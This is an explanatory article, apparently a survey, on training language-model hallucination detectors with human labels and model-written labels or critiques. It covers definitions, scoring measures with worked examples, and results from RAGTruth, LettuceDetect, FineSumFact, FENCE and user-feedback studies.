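# How human and model feedback improve the detection of hallucinations in language model outputs

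## What a hallucination detector does and what feedback it learns from

A hallucination is a statement in a language model's output that is false or that is not supported by a source text given to the model. A hallucination detector is a model that takes generated text, often together with the source text, and reports whether or where the generated text contains a hallucination. Many detectors are themselves language models. They can learn the task from feedback in the form of labels, marked passages, written critiques, rankings or scores. Human feedback comes from people, and model feedback comes from another language model.

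Detectors are needed because hallucinations persist and are hard to spot. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) notes that early language models often produced obvious nonsense, while modern ones make false statements as fluently as true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors to training and testing procedures that score a guess higher than an admission of uncertainty. Measured hallucination rates are also unsteady. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for its Astra model gave a rate of 4.2% at first and 2% about three hours later.

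### False statements and unfaithful ones

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each half of the definition. In the first, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami. Jon Fosse won, so the answer is false regardless of any source document. In the second, a model summarizes an article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the model writes that revenue exceeded them. This is a faithfulness hallucination, a statement that a supplied source text contradicts or does not support, whether or not it is true of the world.

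The same sentence can be a hallucination by one standard and not by the other. Suppose the source text says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked for his address, the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. Liu and colleagues observe that a researcher who works on summarization might call this reply a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not.

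Researchers also disagree over whether to count statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts as hallucinations. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark such statements as hallucinations even if they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the source has no information on payment. Liu and colleagues would label a claim that nobody can evaluate "unknown" and would not count it. A detector trained on the stricter convention will seem to raise false alarms on a test that uses the looser one, although it is applying the convention it learned.

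*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That answer has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. The distinction helps in diagnosing a model but is less useful for detection, because a wrong answer misleads the reader either way and a detector seldom has the training data to compare against. *HAD* (2025), a project that trains detection models, also uses the broader definition, which covers both falsehood and unfaithfulness.

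### What goes in and what comes out

In the commonest set-up the detector receives a source text and a response that some other model wrote from it. Its output can take one of these forms:

- a verdict on the whole response, which either contains a hallucination or does not;
- a verdict on each sentence or claim, a claim being a single assertion that one can check by itself;
- a list of spans, meaning marked stretches of characters in the response.

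Detectors usually produce spans in one of two ways. A classifier can label each token (a word or piece of a word) as hallucinated or not. Alternatively, a language model can write out the hallucinated passages, and a program then searches the response for the same words and records where they start and end. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, chose the second way because it lets the model write out its reasoning first.

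Spans convert easily into coarser verdicts. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of responses from models that use software tools, counts a response as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span. Coarser verdicts cannot be converted back into spans, which is the main argument for locating errors. Huang and Lane (2026) point out in *SHAM-Bench* that a user with only a response-level verdict must discard or recheck the whole text, while spans let the user keep the supported parts and repair the rest.

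### Scoring a detector

Every judgment a detector makes falls into one of four groups. A hit is a hallucination that it flags, and a miss is one that it passes. A false alarm is sound text that it flags, and a correct pass is sound text that it leaves alone. Statisticians call these true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The usual measures follow from the counts:

- Precision is hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of flags that are right.
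- Recall is hits / (hits + misses), the share of hallucinations found.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).
- Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are right.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: hallucinated items flagged, and sound items passed.

In an invented test of 20 responses, 10 contain a hallucination and 10 do not. A reasonably good detector flags 7 of the 10 with a hallucination and 2 of the 10 without. For comparison, the table also shows a detector that flags everything and the average result of one that flips a coin.

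| | Trained detector | Flags everything | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Misses | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Correct passes | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On a balanced test, the detector that flags everything has an accuracy of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Its F1 is still 0.67, only 0.07 below that of a detector that can tell hallucinations from correct outputs. An F1 of 0.70 on a balanced test is therefore a weak result.

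Chance level is the score a detector gets without any information about the texts it judges. It is 0.50 for balanced accuracy and for AUROC, the main measure in *HalluScan* (2026). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. The chance level for F1 depends on the base rate b, the share of cases that are hallucinated. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by flagging every case, whatever the base rate. Its score is then 2b / (1 + b), which is 0.18 when b is 0.10 and 0.95 when b is 0.91.

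The share of hallucinated text varies widely between datasets. In one 2021 summarization dataset in Huang and Lane's benchmark, 91% of responses contain a labeled hallucination and almost half of all words are hallucinated. In the benchmark's set of answers to questions about a supplied passage, about one word in twenty is hallucinated. PsiloQA, a detector trained on synthetic data, scored a span-level F1 of 0.547 on the summaries and 0.072 on the answers. With the words of each set pooled, flagging every word would score roughly 0.63 on the summaries and 0.10 on the answers, so the base rate alone could account for most of the difference between PsiloQA's two scores.

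Accuracy overstates how well a detector works when hallucinations are rare. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), every detector reached 95% to 96% accuracy at marking hallucinated tokens, but the best F1 was 0.35. Only 4% of the tokens were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged no tokens would have matched that accuracy.

The standard measure for spans applies the same formulas to characters. Suppose the source reads "The bridge opened in 1932 and is 500 metres long" and the response reads "The bridge opened in 1923 and carries trams". An annotator marks "1923", which the source contradicts, and "carries trams", which it does not support. The marks cover 4 + 13 = 17 characters, including the space. The detector returns one span, "in 1923", and 4 of its 7 characters are inside the annotator's marks. Precision is 4/7, or 0.57. Recall is 4/17, or 0.24. The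 span-F1 is 2 × 4 / (7 + 17) = 0.33.

At response level, the same output counts as completely correct, because the response contains a hallucination and the detector flagged it. Other span measures are stricter. *ToolHACE* gives credit for a span only if the characters it shares with the annotator's span exceed 75% of the characters that the two spans cover together. Here the overlap is 4 out of 7 characters, so the detector would get no credit, even though it located the incorrect year.

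The gap between levels is large in real tests too. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, report that their detector reaches a response-level F1 of 84.8 (on a scale of 100) but a span-F1 of 63.3 on the same test set. Some of this gap arises because span-F1 penalizes small errors heavily on short spans, where they report that an error of one token can lower the score from 1.0 to 0.2. An improvement in detection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level, the measure and the base rate.

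### The forms of feedback

The bridge example can carry every form of feedback that detectors learn from.

| Form | The bridge example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| True/false label | The response contains a hallucination | Where it is, and how many there are |
| Span | "1923" and "carries trams" | Why these words are wrong |
| Critique | The source gives 1932 and does not mention trams | How much each error matters |
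| Ranking | A verdict that marks both errors is better than one that marks only the year | Whether the better verdict is correct |
| Numerical reward | 0.33 for the answer "in 1923" | Which part of the answer cost the points |

A label is the cheapest of these kinds of feedback and the easiest to check. Unlike a ranking, it also sets the standard for what counts as true. A statement labelled "false" or "unsupported" is a negative example, and one labelled "true" or "supported" is a positive example. (Statisticians use the terms the other way round and call a detected falsehood a "true positive".) *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematically whether a detector needs negative examples.

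A span shows a detector where the error is. If a 150-word response contains one wrong date and the only feedback is the label "hallucinated", any of the 150 words might be at fault. A critique explains in words why the marked text is wrong. One annotation from Niu and colleagues contains a label, a span and a critique. The response advises readers to book a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures. The annotator marked that phrase, classed it as an evident conflict, and copied out the line in the source that gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The source also mentions 20 to 32 weeks, but as the period for good pictures, so a detector given only the span might take a long time to work out what was wrong with it.

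Rankings help when people find it easier to compare two outputs than to grade one. The usual unit is the preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as better. A model can learn from these pairs directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), or through a reward model, which is trained on preferences to score any output. But a comparison is only relative, so one of two critiques will be marked as better even if both fail to flag the wrong year.

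A numerical reward, unlike the other forms of feedback, can be applied to whatever the detector produces. Labels and spans are fixed targets, and supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The detector can therefore find a line of reasoning that no annotator wrote down. The score can be computed without a reward model. Su and colleagues use the span-F1 formula to compute it from spans that people marked. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a right-or-wrong score for the verdict, because the small model that generates the training examples cannot reliably mark where it put the errors.

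Dong and colleagues argue that a span-F1 reward combines three different errors into one number: misplacing a boundary, missing a hallucination, and flagging a true statement. A score of 0.33, for example, does not show which error the detector made. In their method, a larger model therefore reads the detector's reasoning, writes an analysis of the faulty steps, and asks a guiding question, under instructions not to reveal the answer. The detector then tries again.

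### Detection without feedback

Some detectors use no labels. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, samples several answers to the same question from the same model and checks whether they agree. This relies on the assumption that invented answers vary more than answers based on what the model has learned. Semantic entropy builds on this method by grouping the sampled answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. If ten samples all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, and if they divide evenly among five meanings, it is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6. Simpler methods treat a low probability assigned by the model to a token as a warning.

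All of these measure the model's uncertainty and use it as a proxy for error. Alansari and Luqman describe how this fails when a model is confident but wrong, or gives the same false answer every time. Drawing more samples won't expose such a mistake, but a labelled example can.

### Detecting hallucinations and producing fewer

A detector learns from feedback on its verdicts about existing text and is judged by how often those verdicts are right. The same kinds of feedback are used to train a generator, the model that writes the text, to hallucinate less, so results from the two tasks are easy to confuse. Generator training uses feedback on the text itself and aims for a lower rate of hallucination.

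A generator can lower its hallucination rate without getting better at telling true from false. Bang and colleagues note that a model that declines to answer when unsure avoids hallucinating but gains no knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 67%, and MiniCPM5-1B as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. MiniCPM5-1B is very small and presumably refuses most of the questions.

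A good detector can reduce the hallucinations that reach a reader without further training of the models that generate the text. In 2024, Niu and colleagues took pairs of responses from two small models and kept the response in which a detector found fewer hallucinated spans. Of the responses kept, 41.1% contained a hallucination, compared with 52.4% when the choice was random.

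## Detectors trained on human labels

The simplest way to detect hallucinations is to prompt a general language model to read a response and report any errors, without training it on labelled examples. Its score is the baseline for measuring how much training on human labels improves detection.

### What prompted models miss

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) measured this baseline for twelve models in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. They collected 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against supplied evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the responses, spending about six minutes on each, and a second annotator verified every label. The errors include faulty reasoning and ignored instructions as well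 as hallucinations. About 62% of GPT-4's responses and about 80% of Llama 2's contained an error.

On a sample of these responses, human experts reached an average F1 of 95.7 out of 100. The models did far worse, mostly because they missed errors. When the newer of two GPT-4 versions judged GPT-4's responses to the claim-checking task, 95% of its flags were right, but it found only 12% of the errors. Its F1 was 20.8, while a detector that flags responses at random, at the rate errors occur, would score 62.9. Majority voting among several models did not help, nor did sampling several verdicts or adding written checking steps.

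Flagging every response is a harder baseline to beat than flagging at random. By the formula 2b / (1 + b), where b is the base rate of errors, it would score about 77 on GPT-4's responses and 89 on Llama 2's. Of the study's 72 combinations of detector, task and response model, only GPT-4 checking Llama 2's answers to maths problems beats this baseline, with a score of 90.8. The stronger models scored low because they flagged too few responses, but their flags were still informative, since a precision of 95% is far above the base rate of 63%.

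### Finding a mistake and repairing one

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated finding errors from correcting them, which earlier work on self-correction had treated as one ability. They took 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking objects that change hands. For four kinds, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the solutions for the fifth kind. Language models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time.

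In a second experiment, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was and had it continue from there with a new step. On the object-tracking puzzles, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers but made 7% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected only 20% of the wrong answers.

In the main experiments of this work, the model received human labels that marked where the mistake was, so it did not have to detect the mistake itself. These experiments therefore do not show that even minimal human feedback greatly improves the ability of language models to detect hallucinations, although Karbasi and colleagues cite the work as showing this.

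Tyen and colleagues did test detection in a smaller experiment in the same paper. They trained a small version of PaLM 2 on the labelled mistakes from four kinds of puzzle and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each kind. The trained model located mistakes with an average accuracy of 25%, compared with 14% for a much larger version given only a prompt with three examples. The trained model did better on four of the five kinds.

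However, the prompt in that comparison asked for one verdict on the whole solution. When the larger model reasoned about each step separately, it scored 55.7% on the object-tracking puzzles, against 37.7% for the trained model. The trained model does better than the best prompting method for each puzzle on three kinds of puzzle and worse on two. Its accuracy is also well below the 60% to 70% that the researchers estimate is needed for repairs to do more good than harm on most tasks. Labels from other puzzles therefore helped somewhat, but much less than the later citation suggests.

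Later models still had difficulty locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the mistake in a student's solution even when they had the correct solution to compare it with.

### RAGTruth

Puzzles are some distance from a detector's usual job, which is to check a response against a source text. The standard human-labelled dataset for that job is RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues published in 2024. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has supplied. It covers three tasks:

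- Question answering has 989 questions about daily life, each with three retrieved passages.
- Data-to-text writing has 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues. The model writes an overview of each business from a structured record and up to three customer reviews.
- Summarization has 943 news articles.

Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) responded to every input in RAGTruth, producing 17,790 responses. The researchers set aside 150 inputs from each task for testing, which leaves 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. The training and test sets share no inputs, but the same six models wrote the responses in both, so a detector trained on RAGTruth is tested on kinds of error that also appear in its training data.

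The annotators came from a professional vendor and earned $25 an hour. They had to be proficient in English and hold a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field. Each saw the source text with all six responses and marked the hallucinated spans. They classed each span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. Two annotators independently labelled each response. They agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and their span-level agreement was 78.8%. If the two annotations differed considerably, the response went to a third review.

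The annotators found at least one hallucination in 43.1% of the responses and marked 14,289 spans. The rate was 68.6% for business overviews and near 30% for the other two tasks. Some of the marks depend on rules that a reader could not guess. Under one rule, an empty field in a business record means "unknown", so an overview that turns an empty "outdoor seating" field into "no outdoor seating" contains a hallucination. This rule accounts for 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's business overviews.

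### Two ways to learn from marked spans

Researchers have used the RAGTruth spans to train both generative models and token classifiers. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B as a generative detector:

1. A program puts the source text, the response and the instructions into one prompt.
2. It turns the annotators' spans into a target text, which is a list of the hallucinated passages. For the bridge example the list is "1923" and "carries trams". For a sound response the list is empty.
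3. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model so that it gives the target text a higher probability.
4. In use, the trained model writes a list for a new response, and a program searches the response for each passage.

If x is the prompt and the target is the annotators' list, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimizes the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). The loss is large wherever the model gives a low probability to the next token of the list. Each listed passage acts as a negative example, and unmarked text acts as a positive one. The loss is computed over the list's tokens and does not measure how much the model's spans overlap with the annotators'. Reinforcement learning can remove this mismatch by rewarding the overlap directly.

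A token classifier uses an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and produces a numerical description of each token, but does not write. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, built their detector on an encoder called ModernBERT:

1. A program joins the source text, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. Each answer token gets the label 1 if it lies inside a human-marked span and 0 if it does not. The tokens of the source and the question get no label. The encoder reads them, but they do not count in the loss.
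3. A small layer on top of the encoder turns the description of each answer token into a probability p that the token is hallucinated. Training lowers −log p for the hallucinated tokens and −log(1 − p) for the others.
4. In use, a token counts as hallucinated if its probability is above 0.5, and the program merges neighbouring hallucinated tokens into one span.

Suppose the encoder reads "opened in 1923 and carries trams" and gives the six words the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The resulting spans are "1923" and "carries trams". If the probability for "in" had been 0.6, the first span would have been "in 1923".

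The encoder needs much less compute to run. The large version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Llama-2-13B, and checks 30 to 60 responses a second on one graphics processor. If a generative detector copies a passage incorrectly, the search program cannot find it. The encoder cannot make this error. Its drawback is that it cannot write out any reasoning before it answers.

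### Detection before and after training

In the original RAGTruth experiment, GPT-4-turbo with a prompt reached a response-level F1 of 63.4. Its recall was 97.9% and its precision 46.9%, so more than half of its flags were false alarms. GPT-4 flagged much more cautiously in the study by Kamoi and colleagues, which suggests that how readily a prompted model flags depends heavily on the task and the prompt. After one pass through the training set, Llama-2-13B reached an F1 of 78.7. It improved on GPT-4-turbo through higher precision (76.9%), although its recall was lower (80.7%). At span level, the trained model had an F1 of 52.7, compared with 28.3 for GPT-4-turbo.

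The result has been reproduced, although the training can fail. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports five training runs of Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, each with a different random seed. The runs used a method that needs less compute and adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Four runs scored between 77.5 and 79.6, with a mean of 78.75, and the fifth failed to produce usable output. A 7B version averaged 74.83 over its four usable runs, but the difference between the two sizes was not statistically reliable.

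In the best run, the detector flagged 740 of the hallucinated test responses and missed 203, so 943 of the 2,700 test responses are hallucinated. Flagging every response would give an F1 score of 51.8, and GPT-3.5-turbo with a prompt scored only slightly higher, at 52.9.

Niu and colleagues did not report how well Llama-2-13B detects hallucinations before training, so their comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of changing models. Su and colleagues tested the same model before and after training. The table gives span-F1 on the RAGTruth test set, with the unweighted mean of the three tasks in the last column.

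| Detector | Trained on RAGTruth | Summaries | Answers | Business overviews | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | No | 24.1 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 | No | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 42.2 |
| o3 | No | 48.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 19.3 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 44.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | No | 31.5 | 27.8 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
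| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Yes | 52.7 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | No | 47.0 | 34.7 | 49.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | Yes | 52.3 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| LettuceDetect large | Yes | 44.6 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 56.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the human spans raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 16.0 to 50.1. Prompting it to reason before answering had raised its score only to 16.2. Both components of the score improved with fine-tuning, precision from 23.5 to 54.1 and recall from 12.2 to 47.0. The fine-tuned model scored 8 points higher than GPT-5 and came within about a point of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-5 found more of the hallucinated text, with a recall of 71.2, but its precision was only 30.0.

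LettuceDetect scores even higher on this measure despite its small size. Its published overall score is 58.9, calculated by pooling the characters from all three tasks instead of averaging the task scores. Kovács and Recski wrote their own scoring program because the RAGTruth code did not include one for spans, so small differences from other projects' scores may not be meaningful. LettuceDetect is weakest on summaries, where it finds only 35% of the hallucinated text.

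The gain from training is smaller when the starting model is better. It is 34 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 26 for Qwen2.5-14B and 14 for Qwen3-4B-2507, a newer reasoning model. The last gain also reflects some model feedback, because Dong and colleagues, who tested that model, began its training with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping the attempts that best matched the human-labeled spans. The trained models score between 50 and 57, much closer together than before training. If this pattern continues, human labels will improve newer models less than the early results suggest.

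A direct test of that would need the strongest general models of 2026, and the published comparisons lag behind. The span-level comparison by Dong and colleagues still has GPT-5 and o3 as the leading general models, both from 2025. At response level, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, included the newer GPT-5.4-mini. They compared it with Qwen3-4B before and after training on the RAGTruth labels, using AUROC, for which chance is 50:

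| Detector | Summaries | Answers | Business overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 64.2 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 82.0 | 88.8 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 91.8 | 93.5 | 93.4 |

The trained model wins on every task. GPT-5.4-mini is a small member of its family, though, so a larger model might close the gap.

These AUROC figures suggest that training on labels improves a model's ability to tell sound text from unsound text, and doesn't just correct a badly placed cut-off. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, yet training raised it by 14 to 28 points. Moving the cut-off alone would take only a few labels. Mulakkayala and colleagues provide further evidence from a prompted 32B model that estimated how likely each claim in a flagged response was to have support in the source. Its F1 was 54.6 at the usual cut-off of 0.5 and only 58.5 at the best cut-off they tried.

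It is hard to tell how much of the trained detectors' gain comes from detecting errors better and how much from learning RAGTruth's own rules. The test labels follow the same conventions as the training labels, including the one about empty fields. Niu and colleagues explained that rule in their prompts, but a prompt cannot convey every judgment in 15,090 labelled responses. Some of the gain probably comes from learning what these annotators counted as a hallucination, and that part would not carry over to a test with other conventions. Errors in the human labels also affect the measured scores of both trained and prompted detectors.

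### Replies from ordinary users

Professional annotation is slow and expensive, but chatbot users often point out mistakes unprompted. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) examined whether these replies contain information that models lack. They measured whether a model could repair a faulty response with and without the user's reply, but did not train a detector. This tests detection indirectly, because a model without the reply has to find the error before it can fix it.

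The researchers took o3's responses to 500 difficult prompts, mainly about software, maths and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then planted one error in each response while changing as little else as possible. It did this four times per prompt, once for each type of error:

- It reversed a cause and its effect, so that higher interest rates led to inflation instead of the other way round.
- It left out a crucial detail. A database command that should delete inactive users, for example, now deleted all of them.
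- It replaced a name or number with a related but wrong one.
- It reversed a logical condition, such as "only if the user is an administrator".

People checked 64 of the altered responses and judged 92% to be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three simulated user replies for each error. The most informative gave the correction ("Other way around, X causes Y."), the next only named the problem ("That's backward."), and the least informative was just "Nope." or "Wrong." These replies resemble the feedback that detectors learn from, with "Wrong" acting as a label for the whole response and the fuller replies as short critiques.

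Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors without any reply and 95.6% with the correction. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 49% to 81% according to the study's tables (the text gives 43% and 78%). The weaker replies are more informative, since a large gain is unsurprising when the reply contains the answer. Naming the problem added about 6 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen, and a bare "wrong" added about 3 and 10. Even the gain from "wrong" may come partly from learning that there was an error, because the prompt without a reply asked only for a better response.

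The imitation replies are always correct because the model that planted the error also wrote them, but real users are less reliable. In a second test, the researchers used replies from 1,000 real conversations, after removing those that expressed only a personal preference. The share of responses that resolved the user's complaint rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. This evidence is weaker because another model decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and its verdicts agreed only slightly with those of human annotators. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. A response also counted as resolving the complaint if it did what the user asked, even if the user was wrong.

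The planted errors show most clearly what models miss. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when it had the reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both revisions from each case, one made with the reply and one without, and asked which was better. It chose the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time and preferred the uncorrected one 39% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 81% of the time on the equivalent cases from Qwen3-8B, whose failures were easier to spot.

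The study's title overstates this result, since Gemini 3.1 Pro can detect most of the planted errors under easier conditions. It preferred the original response at least 96% of the time when the altered one differed in little but the error. The revisions differed in many other ways, and the judge tended to favour improvements in style. Even so, models seem to miss some of the same errors. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, it picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time for errors that it could repair without help, but only 72.2% for errors that it could repair only with a user's reply. A model that labels a detector's training data may therefore be least reliable on the errors that the detector most needs to learn.

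## Detectors trained on labels written by other models

Many projects avoid the cost of human annotation by having a language model write the labels. This model is called the teacher, and the model trained on its labels, usually a smaller one, is called the student. The student gets far more examples this way, but it may also learn the teacher's mistakes.

### Human and model labels compared

The most direct comparison is *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024). Ten language models summarized 10,877 documents, including news articles, interviews, meeting transcripts and medical papers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then compared each summary with its document. For each sentence of the summary, it wrote a one-line reason and chose one of nine categories, such as "no error" or "entity error" (the wrong person or thing). The resulting dataset,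 FineSumFact, contains 102,640 labelled summaries. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to reproduce the reasons and categories through supervised fine-tuning.

Oh and colleagues trained a second copy of the small model on 5,853 human-labelled summaries from four existing collections. They tested both copies on 693 other human-labelled summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy per sentence.

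| Detector | Training labels | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Human, 5,853 summaries | 69.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Model, 102,640 summaries | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B (the teacher) | None | 77.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | None | 79.3 |

Model labels gave a larger gain than human labels, 16 points compared with 12.4. But the model-labelled set is 17.5 times as large, and Oh and colleagues report no comparison at equal size, so the result does not show that a single model label is as good as a human one.

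The two sets also differ in topic. About 71% of the human-labelled training summaries are of news articles, while 77% of the test summaries are of interviews and meetings. Yet the human-trained copy is furthest behind on news, not on interviews and meetings, where this mismatch should hurt it most. On news summaries, the correlation between the detector's scores and people's scores was 0.40 before training, 0.57 after training on model labels and 0.29 after training on human labels. This may be because the human news labels come from nine older datasets with different rules, whereas one model labelled all of FineSumFact using one prompt. The evidence is weak, though, because the test has only 111 news summaries.

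### What a model label is worth

Oh and colleagues estimate that five model labels are likely worth one human label. They base this on training runs with parts of FineSumFact:

| Share of FineSumFact | Summaries | Summaries per human-labelled one | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12,830 | 2.2 | 68.6 |
| 25% | 25,660 | 4.4 | 71.6 |
| 50% | 51,320 | 8.8 | 69.4 |
| 100% | 102,640 | 17.5 | 73.4 |

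The copy trained on human labels scored 69.8. A copy trained on a quarter of FineSumFact, which has 4.4 times as many labels as the human set, beat that score. The estimate that five model labels are worth one human label appears to be this ratio rounded up. But a copy trained on half of FineSumFact scored slightly below the human-trained copy, and by the same reasoning, almost nine model labels would not be worth one human label.

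The uneven scores are probably noise. The test has 1,316 sound sentences and 439 faulty ones, so each balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, before counting differences between training runs. The copies trained on the three partial sets all scored within two points of the human-trained copy, so the results fit an exchange rate of two to one about as well as nine to one.

The exact rate matters little in practice because model labels are much cheaper than human ones. GPT-4-turbo checked the 693 test summaries for $13.30, or about two cents each. In the study by Kamoi and colleagues, people took about six minutes per response. At the $25 an hour that RAGTruth's annotators earned, each human label would cost $2.50, as much as about 130 model labels.

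The reasons and error categories made little difference to accuracy. The student scored 73.0 with only true/false labels from the same teacher, 71.9 when the labels came with reasons, and 73.4 with both reasons and categories. The extra detail may have helped the student rank the summarizers by reliability, since the correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.87. The student also learned to name the type of error, but its average accuracy over seven types was only 27.8%, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

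### Written critiques

Other projects have trained detectors on longer critiques, and several of them report scores on the same benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. Tang (2024), in *MiniCheck*, built it from existing datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a statement. It originally had ten datasets, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the addition of an eleventh. The datasets cover summaries, answers to questions and claims taken from Wikipedia, so a detector that has only learned patterns specific to one dataset should do poorly. Tang also trained a detector, itself called MiniCheck, on synthetic examples from GPT-4. It has only 770 million parameters but is about as accurate as GPT-4 on the benchmark.

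Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, combined human labels with model critiques to train a detector called FENCE:

1. Llama-3-70B reads a claim and a source document from a dataset with human labels. It writes a critique, followed by a verdict of "supported", "contradictory" or "unverified".
2. A program compares the verdict with the human label and discards the example if they differ. The critique leads up to the verdict, so a correct verdict suggests that the critique is sound.
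3. Llama-3-8B learns to write the critique and then the verdict.

Training a detector on labels alone minimizes −log p(l | c, d), where c is the claim, d is the document and l is the label. When each example also includes a critique r, training minimizes −log p(r | c, d) − log p(l | c, d, r). The first term trains the detector to compare the claim with the relevant part of the document, and the second trains it to predict the label from that comparison.

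Xie and colleagues also added new source documents to about half of the examples. Llama-3-70B searched the web, Wikipedia and a database of facts for each claim, and the program kept the results if they led to the same verdict as the human label. When the researchers checked 45 examples by hand, 43 of the critiques and 44 of the new documents were accurate.

Llama-3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 66.4 on LLM-AggreFact before training. Training on human labels alone raised it by 5.4 points to 71.8. Adding critiques raised it another 1.9 points to 73.7, and adding the new documents as well raised it to 74.7.

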